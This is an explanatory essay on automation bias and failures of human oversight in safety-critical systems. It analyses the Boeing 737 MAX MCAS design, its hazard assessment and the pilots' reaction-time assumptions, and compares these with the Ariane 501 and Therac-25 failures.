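# Automation bias and failures of human oversight in safety-critical systems, with the Boeing 737 MAX as the recurring case

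## Human supervisors, automated systems and the two 737 MAX crashes

Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It is one of several failures that occur when a person must watch a machine and catch its mistakes. Researchers in human factors, the discipline that fits equipment to the people who use it, have studied these failures for decades in power stations, chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, because flight recorders let investigators reconstruct what the machine and the crew did, second by second.

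Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and are now a standard example of failed human oversight. In both, flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) trimmed the aircraft nose-down because of a false sensor reading. The design relied on the pilots to stop MCAS, but they did not regain control. Some of the concepts that writers commonly apply to the crashes fit them badly.

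### What remains for the person

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, has a human factors standard with a chapter on automation. *Automation* (2003) defines the term as a device or system independently performing a function that a human formerly carried out. The person who gives up that function usually takes on a new one, which engineers call supervisory control.

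Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, collected the views of nine specialists on what supervisory control consists of. In the strict sense, one or more people set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it occasionally and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop by sensing the state of a process, acting on it and sensing the result without waiting for further orders. Cruise control in a car works this way. In a broader sense, the term also covers a computer that condenses data into a display, or that turns a general command into detailed actions without immediate feedback to the person who gave it.

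The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. The more capable the staff are, the less the manager is involved in the process. The drawback, as Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out, is that the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, and in a complex system cannot be aware of everything happening.

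Their simplest example is an elevator attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. Larger systems call for a five-step cycle in which the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors how it carries out the instructions, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other quickly, while learning feeds back into planning only after a long delay. Sheridan listed six functions in a separate short statement in *Automation*, because he counted diagnosing a problem and intervening in it as two functions. The distinction is useful because a person may know how to throw a switch but not recognize when it needs to be thrown.

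How much of the cycle falls to the person varies between systems. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy described, extreme abnormalities trigger the main safety systems electronically, but people must take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures entirely themselves. In 1984 the specialists thought people were far better than computers at handling nonroutine circumstances in most complex processes, partly because engineers could not write down equations and criteria for such cases.

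### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of what goes wrong with this division of labor is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper mainly about process industries, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Her central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may become.

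Bainbridge's argument starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove them from the system. She held that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. She conceded that people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them, because the figures are difficult to interpret. Designers also leave the operator with the tasks they do not know how to automate. Because nobody chose these tasks to suit human abilities, the operator may end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs and little support for doing them.

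The operator is left mostly to watch the automatic system, and to take over or call someone more experienced when it fails. Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Skill in timing and sizing these adjustments fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automated process may have become a beginner again. If he takes over and the plant responds oddly, he will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or his last adjustment was clumsy. He also takes over because something has already gone wrong, and the job then arguably requires more skill and a lighter workload than average.

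Knowledge decays in a similar way. People quickly retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by operating it and seeing the results, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation could not be expected to have those skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this and must decide on minimal information.

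Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is not working. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

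Bainbridge saw a more serious difficulty in asking operators to check a computer that the plant's owner installed because it does the job better than they do. The computer weighs more variables, and does so faster, so nobody can verify its decisions in real time. The operator can at most judge whether a decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible when the computer is there because human judgment was inadequate.

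Operators need practice to maintain their skills, but a reliable system gives them few chances to get it, and a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to work out what to do when the instructions fall short. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

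This reasoning rests on a modest number of studies, and Bainbridge did not claim that automation always makes performance worse. She cited experiments by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Manual shutdown is feasible when a process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. She noted that an aircraft in flight is harder to handle than most plants because the crew cannot shut it down and have to stabilize it instead.

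Nearly thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited the original list in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persist.

### Which part of the task, and which failure

Designers can automate part of a task. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages that can each be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

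Automation can handle four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. When a car closes on a slower one ahead, radar measures the gap and the closing speed, and a computer calculates the seconds left before impact, chooses hard braking over a gentle slowdown and applies the brakes. Some cars automate only the first two stages and light a warning on the dashboard. The driver still has to decide and brake, and can ignore a false warning after seeing that the road is empty. In a car that automates all four stages, the driver's remaining role is to override the brakes if the car stops for a shadow, perhaps with a truck close behind. MCAS also automated all four stages. It read a sensor, compared the reading with a threshold and moved the tail without needing a pilot's agreement.

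The stages are useful for describing what a machine does, but it is less clear that they predict what people will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, agreeing with a critique by Kaber, accepted that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves a gap between the models' predictions and real-life observations.

Four terms recur in the study of how supervision fails, and driving illustrates them too. A driver shows automation bias, defined above, when he changes lanes without looking over his shoulder because the blind-spot light is off. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real risk of failure warrants, as when a driver reads messages on the highway because the lane-keeping system has never failed before. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect and cannot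 readily explain, such as braking suddenly on an empty road. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people take over a task more slowly or less well when they have been watching it instead of doing it, as when a driver has to take the wheel in the middle of a bend after an hour of hands-off travel. People confuse these terms partly because a single accident can involve several of the problems they describe.

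### The controls and sensors in the case

An airliner's pilot raises or lowers the nose with the tail. Pulling or pushing the control column moves the elevator, a hinged flap along the rear edge of the horizontal tail. The larger surface in front of the elevator is the stabilizer, which on the 737 tilts slowly as a whole. Its angle sets the nose-up or nose-down balance, which pilots call trim. The pilot of a badly trimmed aircraft has to keep pulling or pushing the column to hold a steady path, which takes almost no force when the trim is right. The stabilizer is large enough to overpower the elevator. In its review of the 737 MAX, the FAA (2020) found that multiple MCAS commands had put the stabilizer so far out of trim that the crew could not counter it with the elevator alone.

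Pilots can move the stabilizer with an electric motor or by hand. Switches on the outboard side of each control wheel run the motor to trim the nose up or down. To move the stabilizer by hand, the pilots crank a trim wheel beside each pilot's knee. The wheel also turns whenever the stabilizer moves, so the pilots can see the movement. Two cutout switches on the stand between the seats disconnect the motor from the pilots' electric switches and from the autopilot. They also stop MCAS, which uses the same motor, leaving the crew with only the hand crank.

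Crews had a procedure for a runaway stabilizer, one that keeps moving when nobody has commanded it. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a review by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of how the FAA approved MCAS, lists the steps. The pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle if they are on, set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and trim by hand.

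Angle of attack (AOA) is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. As it increases, the wing produces more lift, up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle, the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing's upper surface and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. A vane on each side of the 737's forward fuselage measures AOA by aligning itself with the airflow. When the measured angle gets too close to the critical one, a motor called the stick shaker rattles the control column to warn the pilot. A falsely high reading can therefore trigger a convincing stall warning in an aircraft that is flying normally, and on the 737 MAX it could also activate MCAS.

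### The two crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. According to the NTSB, both accidents began with a falsely high reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor, about 20 degrees above the right sensor's on the Lion Air aircraft and about 59 degrees above it on the Ethiopian aircraft. MCAS then repeatedly trimmed the nose down while the pilots tried to trim it back up. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS before the first crash, and the Indonesian investigators' report, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), lists it as an undisclosed system.

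Investigators attributed the Lion Air crash to a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to ITV's *Lion Air crash report points to design flaws, poor pilot training* (2019). The pilots' role only partly resembled the supervision that Sheridan and Bainbridge described. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off, so both crews were flying by hand when it activated, rather than just watching. They had not planned what MCAS should do or given it instructions, and the Lion Air crew could hardly monitor a function that was missing from their manuals.

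The pilots were, however, left with the task that Bainbridge said designers leave to operators. MCAS could not recognize a false reading from its sensor, so the pilots had to diagnose the failure and intervene within minutes, while the stick shaker rattled and alerts indicated that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB judged that the crews "lacked tools to identify the most effective response."

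## Automation used beyond the conditions it was designed for

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and let it move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. The two crews encountered a revised version that also worked at low speed, where a single command could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees.

A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. Designers go beyond that envelope when they change what a system does, or where it operates, without repeating the work that showed it to be safe. They may extend a function to new conditions, as when a carmaker lets drivers use a highway lane-keeping system on city streets, where its camera must deal with parked cars and faded markings. They may give a function more power. If an emergency brake that could only slow a car can now stop it, a false alarm that used to cause a jolt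 may cause a rear-end collision. They may also put old software into a new machine, which may be faster or lack a protective device that compensated for the software's faults. Boeing extended MCAS to new conditions and gave it more power in the same revision.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 MAX was the 12th derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Its new engine, the CFM LEAP-1B, had a redesigned nacelle (the housing around the engine) and a larger fan than the previous generation's engine. According to the NTSB, Boeing's early tests and analysis showed that the engine and nacelle tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack and middling Mach numbers (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound).

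This matters most when a pilot tightens a turn. The pilot pulls on the column, the angle of attack rises, and the load on the wings grows to several times the aircraft's weight. US rules require the force needed to pull the column to increase with the load, so that the pilot can feel how heavily the wings are loaded. If the engine housings also push the nose up, the column gets lighter as the wing nears a stall, and the pilot can easily pull too far.

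KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) gives two reasons for correcting the problem. The MAX had to meet the rule that its pitch controls must not get lighter on the approach to a stall, and Boeing needed it to handle enough like the previous 737 that pilots could switch without simulator training. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS as an extension of the Speed Trim System, an existing function that moves the stabilizer to help hold the speed the pilot has set.

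Boeing originally designed MCAS for one maneuver, the windup turn, in which a pilot progressively tightens a turn so that load and angle of attack increase together. MCAS would tilt the stabilizer slightly nose-down during the turn, which made the pilot pull harder, and would tilt it back once the angle of attack had fallen. Boeing did not expect airline crews to encounter MCAS in normal operation.

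### The 2016 revision

Boeing assessed the hazards of this first version in late 2012, when its limit was 0.6 degrees. Later flight tests showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, in wings-level flight with the flaps up. Boeing wanted the aircraft to behave better near the stall and pilots to be able to identify the stall more clearly. In March 2016 it decided to revise MCAS. The new limit was 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers and decreased to 0.65 degrees at high ones, so MCAS hardly changed at high speed but could move the tail about four times as far as the original version at low speed.

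The larger number made aerodynamic sense because slow air pushes weakly on a stabilizer, which has to tilt further to have the same effect. But this reasoning holds only for a real stall, which at low altitude happens at low airspeed, while a false reading can come at any speed. On the Lion Air flight, the first officer's instruments showed 318 knots less than three minutes after takeoff. At that height this is only about half the speed of sound, and later in the flight single MCAS commands still moved the stabilizer by about two degrees. MCAS therefore had most of its low-speed authority at an airspeed where the stabilizer was much more powerful than near a stall.

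As delivered, MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on Mach number. KNKT lists its inputs as air/ground status, flap position, angle of attack, pitch rate, true airspeed and Mach number. The list does not include a measure of load, even though MCAS began as an aid in high-load turns. Dominic Gates and Mike Baker of the *Seattle Times* reported in June 2019 that the first version had required both a high load and a high angle of attack to activate. An aircraft can stall slowly in level flight without any unusual load, so the load requirement would have kept the revised MCAS from serving its new purpose. It would also have kept a faulty angle-of-attack sensor from triggering MCAS in ordinary flight.

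Boeing had to weaken another safeguard to make MCAS work. On the 737, pulling the column back normally cuts off any electric command that is trimming the nose down, because the pilot presumably wants the nose up. In a windup turn, however, the pull may be what brings the aircraft close to a stall, and MCAS is supposed to trim against it. Boeing therefore modified the switch under the first officer's column so that it would not interrupt the trim while MCAS was active. In both accidents, the pilots were pulling because MCAS had pushed the nose down, and pulling no longer stopped the trim.

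### One vane, and a command that could repeat

Each of the MAX's two flight control computers reads the angle-of-attack vane on its own side, and only one computer, the master, runs MCAS on a given flight. The left computer is the master when the aircraft powers up, and the two then alternate from flight to flight. Lion Air 610 was the aircraft's first flight of the day, so the left computer ran MCAS using data from the faulty vane. MCAS did not compare the two vanes' readings. Boeing could have designed it to do so, but the hazard grade Boeing had assigned did not require the comparison.

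The angle-of-attack vane had a good record. Boeing told investigators of 25 stick shaker activations on the 737 in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, most of them due to angle-of-attack failures. Those failures occurred on aircraft without MCAS, where they did not move the stabilizer. KNKT argued that Boeing should have foreseen and assessed such failures because it knew of the 25 events.

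The pilots could stop or reverse MCAS at any time with their electric trim switches. Doing so also reset the function, and MCAS issued a new nose-down command if the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming. The design relied on pilots to keep trimming until the aircraft was back in balance, so that each new command would start from the same trim position as the last. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated false activation during development and judged it no worse than a single false activation, because they expected pilots to trim out each command in full.

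Boeing reviewed its hazard assessment after the 2016 revision and updated the description of MCAS in the flight control system document. It did not update the Stabilizer System Safety Assessment, which analyzes failures of stabilizer control. That assessment still specified much less stabilizer movement per low-speed activation than MCAS could now produce. KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known of the change.

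Accounts differ on whether Boeing tested the new limit in a simulator. According to one passage of the Indonesian report, pilots flew the full low-speed command in Boeing's engineering simulator and rated the effect as minor. According to another, Boeing simulated a false command only up to 0.6 degrees, not the new limit of 2.5. The NTSB wrote that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in the motion simulator after the change, which fits the first version better. Both agencies agree that the tests did not include a false angle-of-attack reading.

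### How partial corrections add up

The flight data make it possible to work out why repetition mattered so much. The trim indicator in the cockpit counts in units of one degree, with 0 at full nose-down. The first automatic command after the Lion Air crew raised the flaps lasted about 10 seconds. If a full command of 2.5 degrees takes 10 seconds, the stabilizer moves at

2.5 ÷ 10 = 0.25 degrees per second.

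Other figures from KNKT roughly agree. The indicator fell from 6.1 to 3.8 units during that first command, or 0.23 units per second, and elsewhere the report gives 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees per second.

The pilots' own trim was slower. At one point the captain held the switch for a total of eight seconds and brought the indicator from 4.67 back to 6.27 units, which is 0.2 units per second. At that rate he would need 12.5 seconds to undo a 10-second command.

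Suppose the aircraft is in balance at 6.0 units, the false reading persists and MCAS completes each command. The pilot responds every time by trimming nose-up for five seconds, which recovers one unit, or two-fifths of the MCAS command. If each command lowers the trim by *m* degrees and the pilot restores *p*, the trim after *n* rounds is 6.0 − *n*(*m* − *p*). The table compares this pilot with one who also restores two-fifths of each command, but under the original limit of 0.6 degrees.

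| Command | 2.5° limit: after MCAS | 2.5° limit: after pilot's trim | 0.6° limit: after MCAS | 0.6° limit: after pilot's trim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0 (full nose-down) | – | 4.3 | 4.6 |

Under the revised limit, each round takes 20 seconds: ten for MCAS, five for the pilot and five of waiting. The stabilizer reaches its stop about 66 seconds after the first command begins. Under the original limit, a pilot who undoes the same proportion of each command is left with a mild imbalance after four commands. A pilot who trims for the same five seconds has no imbalance, because three seconds are enough to undo 0.6 degrees. The same trimming habit was therefore adequate with the first version of MCAS but dangerous with the second.

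Because MCAS resets when the pilot uses the trim switches, a pilot who never touches them gets only one command, which stops at 3.5 units, and has to hold the column back against it. KNKT lists this as one of three ways to counter MCAS, along with trimming fully after each command and using the cutout switches. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS could not have guessed that, after two commands, trimming a little each time would leave them worse off than not trimming at all.

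The Lion Air flight was less regular than the table. The captain cut most MCAS commands short and usually trimmed enough to keep the indicator above 5 units. After he handed over control, the indicator fell from 5.4 to 0.3 units in under 50 seconds, as MCAS trimmed nose down for about 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose up for about eight. By then the first officer was pulling with 93 pounds of force. The certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for a short two-handed effort.

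KNKT calculated that two uncorrected cycles of 2.5 degrees each would have moved the stabilizer to its nose-down limit if it started level with the fuselage, 4.2 degrees from that limit. The Lion Air sequence began at 6.1 units, so reaching the limit would have taken three cycles.

### Ariane 501 and Therac-25

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software carried over from Ariane 4 in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and motion. One routine aligned the system before launch and kept running for some 40 seconds of flight, although on Ariane 5 it served no purpose after liftoff. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had protected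 some conversions of this kind against overflow but not this one, because Ariane 4 would still be moving slowly sideways while the routine ran, and the value could not get that large. That assumption did not hold for Ariane 5, which built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast. The number overflowed, and the main and backup units, which ran the same software, both shut down. The main unit sent diagnostic data that the flight computer treated as flight data, and the computer swung the engine nozzles hard over.

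Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened. The company had reused software from earlier models but removed some of the hardware that made those models safe. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits that prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration, whereas the Therac-25 left much of that protection to software. In one fault, an operator who corrected a treatment entry within a few seconds could leave the machine with mismatched settings, so that it delivered a far stronger beam than the screen showed. A related fault turned out to exist in the Therac-20, where it had blown fuses but hurt nobody. The reused code had a clean record because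 the older hardware had prevented its errors from harming patients.

Both cases involved old software in a new machine. The Therac-25's software also gained authority, because it now had final control over whether the beam fired. MCAS was new code, but Boeing carried over an existing sensor and existing knowledge of what happened when that sensor failed.

### When extension is dangerous

Engineers routinely extend proven functions, usually without trouble. KNKT observes that an aircraft's behavior in a stall is hard to model in advance, and that modifying control software during flight tests is not uncommon. Writing new software also carries risks, because it brings new mistakes and has no service record. The system that certified the MAX also had a strong safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) cites a five-year worldwide average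 of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Three disasters cannot show how often extending a function goes wrong, because they leave out every extension that caused no trouble.

These cases share a feature that most harmless extensions probably lack. In each, the designers had reason to think the function would still do its normal job after the change, but the change affected what would happen when something was wrong or out of range. Investigators did not fault MCAS for its performance in a real approach to a stall, but a false vane reading that used to shake the control column could now push the stabilizer to its stop. Ariane's alignment routine had worked for years, and the value that overflowed was correct. A software fault that used to blow a fuse could now burn a patient.

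A long record of safe service is therefore good evidence only while whatever limited the damage from errors is still in place. In these cases, the limits were a small stabilizer movement, a rocket speed low enough to keep a value within range, and a set of protective circuits. Before extending a function, a designer can ask what kept its past errors from causing harm and whether the change removes that protection. If it does, the failure cases need new tests, even if normal operation has already passed.

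The original MCAS would not have been a good design by this standard either if it had relied on a single vane. But limiting each command to 0.6 degrees would have given the crew far more time, and they might have been able to correct the problem with trim without understanding it.

The rules did not require anyone to assess the aircraft as a whole. Under the Changed Product Rule, the manufacturer of a derivative aircraft has to show only that the changed parts, and the parts affected by the changes, comply with the regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review brought together 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, under an independent chairman. It found that the FAA had followed the rule and that the rule worked for discrete changes, but did not adequately address cumulative effects, the integration of systems or human factors. It recommended that regulators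 evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, treating the flight crew and the maintenance crew as part of it. The MCAS design combined a vane with a long record, a modest addition to the trim system and an emergency procedure that pilots already knew, each of which could look acceptable when assessed separately.

In *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, the panel's chairman, Hart (2019), said MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". He asked whether inadequate communication was part of the reason nobody had addressed the consequences of designing the software for high-speed turns and then modifying it for low speed. This is weaker evidence than the finding about the rule because Hart was asking a question, and the panel had not checked whether its members agreed on their recommendations.

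Writing the limits of an approval into the approval itself would help, but the MAX's rudder cable, which played no part in either crash, shows that this is not enough. In 1997 the FAA accepted the cable's routing on the previous generation of the 737, although fragments from a bursting engine could damage it. The agency warned Boeing in writing that new engines or more thrust would require a fresh review. The MAX had new engines. According to a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which was harshly critical of the FAA, the agency's managers in 2016 offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree, and in January 2017 an expert panel found that the method fell short of the minimum level of safety. The managers approved the design anyway.

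## Counting on the pilot in the safety assessment

Boeing could run MCAS from a single vane because it had graded unwanted MCAS operation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, the second-lowest of four grades. It reached that grade by assuming that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. If its engineers had assumed a slower crew, the same failure could have received a higher grade. The FAA does not accept a design in which one failed sensor can cause a hazard of the highest grade.

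### How a grade becomes a requirement

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list how each aircraft function can fail and grade each failure by its effects. MCAS, for example, could fail to activate when needed, which Boeing graded "minor", or it could activate when it wasn't needed, as happened in both crashes.

For each failure, the engineers work out what the aircraft will do and how the crew will respond, then grade the outcome after that response. Suppose the stabilizer starts moving nose-down by itself. If the pilot stops it quickly, the passengers may feel a dip and the crew has some extra work. If nobody stops it, the aircraft dives. The grade therefore depends on what the engineers expect the pilot to do.

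The grade then determines how rarely the failure may happen, as an average per flight hour.

| Grade | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew or slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or a clear increase in workload | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to be relied on | 1 in 10 million hours |
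| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion hours, and never from a single failure |

A sensor that fails once in a million hours is reliable enough by itself if its failure is classed as major, but not if it is classed as hazardous. For a hazardous failure, the designer might add a second sensor and have the computer compare the two. If the sensors fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours.

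The FAA wrote this scheme into its regulations for large aircraft in August 2024, in a rule titled *System Safety Assessments*. Under the rule, catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. Hazardous failures must be "extremely remote" and major ones "remote", and FAA guidance sets the numerical probability for each term. The rule also restricts designs in which a hidden fault and one further failure would cause a catastrophe. An advisory group had recommended an update long before, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review complained that the delay let manufacturers use "geriatric guidance" from 1988.

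However, Boeing already used the four grades when it assessed the MAX. The 2024 rule would not by itself have changed the grade Boeing gave MCAS, because the stricter requirements apply only after someone has decided how bad a failure would be.

### Boeing's four assumptions

Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on these four assumptions, among others, when it assessed MCAS hazards in a simulator:

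1. Pilots readily recognize an uncommanded input and can override it by moving the controls in the usual direction, without a special procedure.
2. Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot acts immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by retrimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. Crews follow the emergency procedures that they have learned by heart.

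Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots when assessing the flight controls of all its models. In a 2019 presentation to the NTSB, it explained how these assumptions led to a hazard rating of "major". Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the column getting heavier, and that they could return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim. If the stabilizer kept moving, they would recognize a runaway and follow the runaway stabilizer procedure.

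This reasoning fitted MCAS loosely. Because MCAS worked in separate bursts, the crew did not see the continuous movement of a typical runaway. The column could hold the aircraft level after one command, but Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that it became too heavy to move after two uncorrected commands. The last assumption was doubtful even for an ordinary runaway. According to a 2020 Senate Commerce Committee staff report, crews at many US airlines followed the runaway procedure from a checklist, not from memory.

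Boeing gave unwanted MCAS operation a higher grade, hazardous, in the wider range of conditions that an airliner enters only occasionally, such as very steep turns. That grade called for a frequency of no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing met the target partly by counting the small chance, 1 in 1,000, that the aircraft would be in those conditions when the failure occurred. The failure itself could then be as frequent as

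(1 in 10 million) ÷ (1 in 1,000) = 1 in 10,000.

This calculation allowed ten times as many failures in the hazardous case as in the major one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing which flight conditions to test, and that using it to meet a reliability target was not standard industry practice.

### A simulator test without the alarms

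Boeing's pilots assessed the hazard in an engineering simulator. Engineers made the stabilizer move as fast and for as long as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop.

The engineers did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, so the pilots faced neither the stick shaker nor the other alerts that accompanied it in both crashes. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the pilots' response to the movement, whatever had caused it. That is a reasonable way to find out how hard the aircraft is to control, but a poor test of whether pilots will recognize the problem, because the cause determines what else they see and hear. A driver whose car pulls to one side will probably suspect a tire, but he may well check the brakes first if the brake light comes on and the speedometer drops to zero at the same moment.

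Boeing's staff had discussed faulty sensors during development. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reproduces several of their emails. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was not true of the aircraft Boeing delivered.

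A week later, participants in a review meeting considered a reading stuck too high. They noted that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would react to the same failure and that MCAS was "small in comparison", and they saw no need for a redesign. They took the other systems' reactions as a reason to worry less about MCAS, but the NTSB later concluded that those reactions could make it harder for a crew to choose the right procedure. After the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that it had identified erroneous angle-of-attack data as a possible failure but, on engineering judgment, had not analyzed it.

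### Four seconds

FAA flight-test guidance calls for test pilots to wait before correcting a fault introduced for the test. The wait is often one second for recognizing the fault and three more for reacting. It makes the test more demanding, since test pilots know which fault is coming and could otherwise correct it at once.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to have turned this waiting time into a prediction that an airline pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would cover

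0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome without trouble. A pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees.

The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's figures. The three-second reaction time goes back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had measured substantially longer times, even for events they expected. FAA studies of private and other general aviation pilots had found delays of many seconds and sometimes many minutes. Manufacturers still had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they could assume one second without any evidence.

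A late response also makes the remedy harder, because after using the cutout switches the crew must trim with a hand crank, which takes more force to turn as the aircraft flies faster and further out of trim. The panel therefore wanted the FAA to account for crews who use the switches before trimming the aircraft back into balance.

Boeing had its own evidence that some pilots would need longer than four seconds. In 2012, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing pilots faced a runaway stabilizer in a simulator during a windup turn. One pilot, with good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds, and Boeing judged the failure hazardous. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and could not stop the aircraft from exceeding its speed limit, an outcome Boeing judged catastrophic.

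The engineer who reported the results asked two test pilots whether hazardous was the right grade, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" because not every pilot would react quickly enough. Boeing kept the hazardous grade. Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the finding about slow reactions but described four seconds as the typical reaction time.

One slow run is not enough to estimate how often pilots are slow. The stabilizer in these tests also kept moving until somebody stopped it, and the aircraft was in a steep turn, so the result does not apply directly to level flight, for which Boeing had chosen the grade of major. The result does show that a few seconds' delay was enough to move the same fault up a grade. Michael Teal, the MAX's former chief project engineer, told the committee's staff he had always known that a runaway would be catastrophic if the pilots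 did not intervene. The grade, however, depended on how likely they were to intervene in time.

### What happens when some crews fail

An assessment that takes the crew's recovery for granted in effect sets the chance of failure at zero. A simple formula allows for other values:

accident rate = failure rate × probability that the crew does not recover.

The 737's earlier record gives a rough failure rate. Boeing's figure of 25 stick shaker activations in 240 million flight hours works out to about 1 in 10 million hours, or 100 per billion. A major grade would have allowed up to 10,000 per billion. The table shows how many accidents per billion flight hours would result from each rate. The target for a catastrophic outcome is no more than one per billion hours.

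| Crews that do not recover | Accidents at 100 failures per billion hours | Accidents at 10,000 failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 50 | 5,000 |

If the sensors are as reliable as the record suggests, the design just meets the target when 99 in 100 crews recover. If only 90 in 100 recover, it misses the target by a factor of ten. If the sensors are only as reliable as the grade required, 9,999 in 10,000 crews would have to recover to meet the target.

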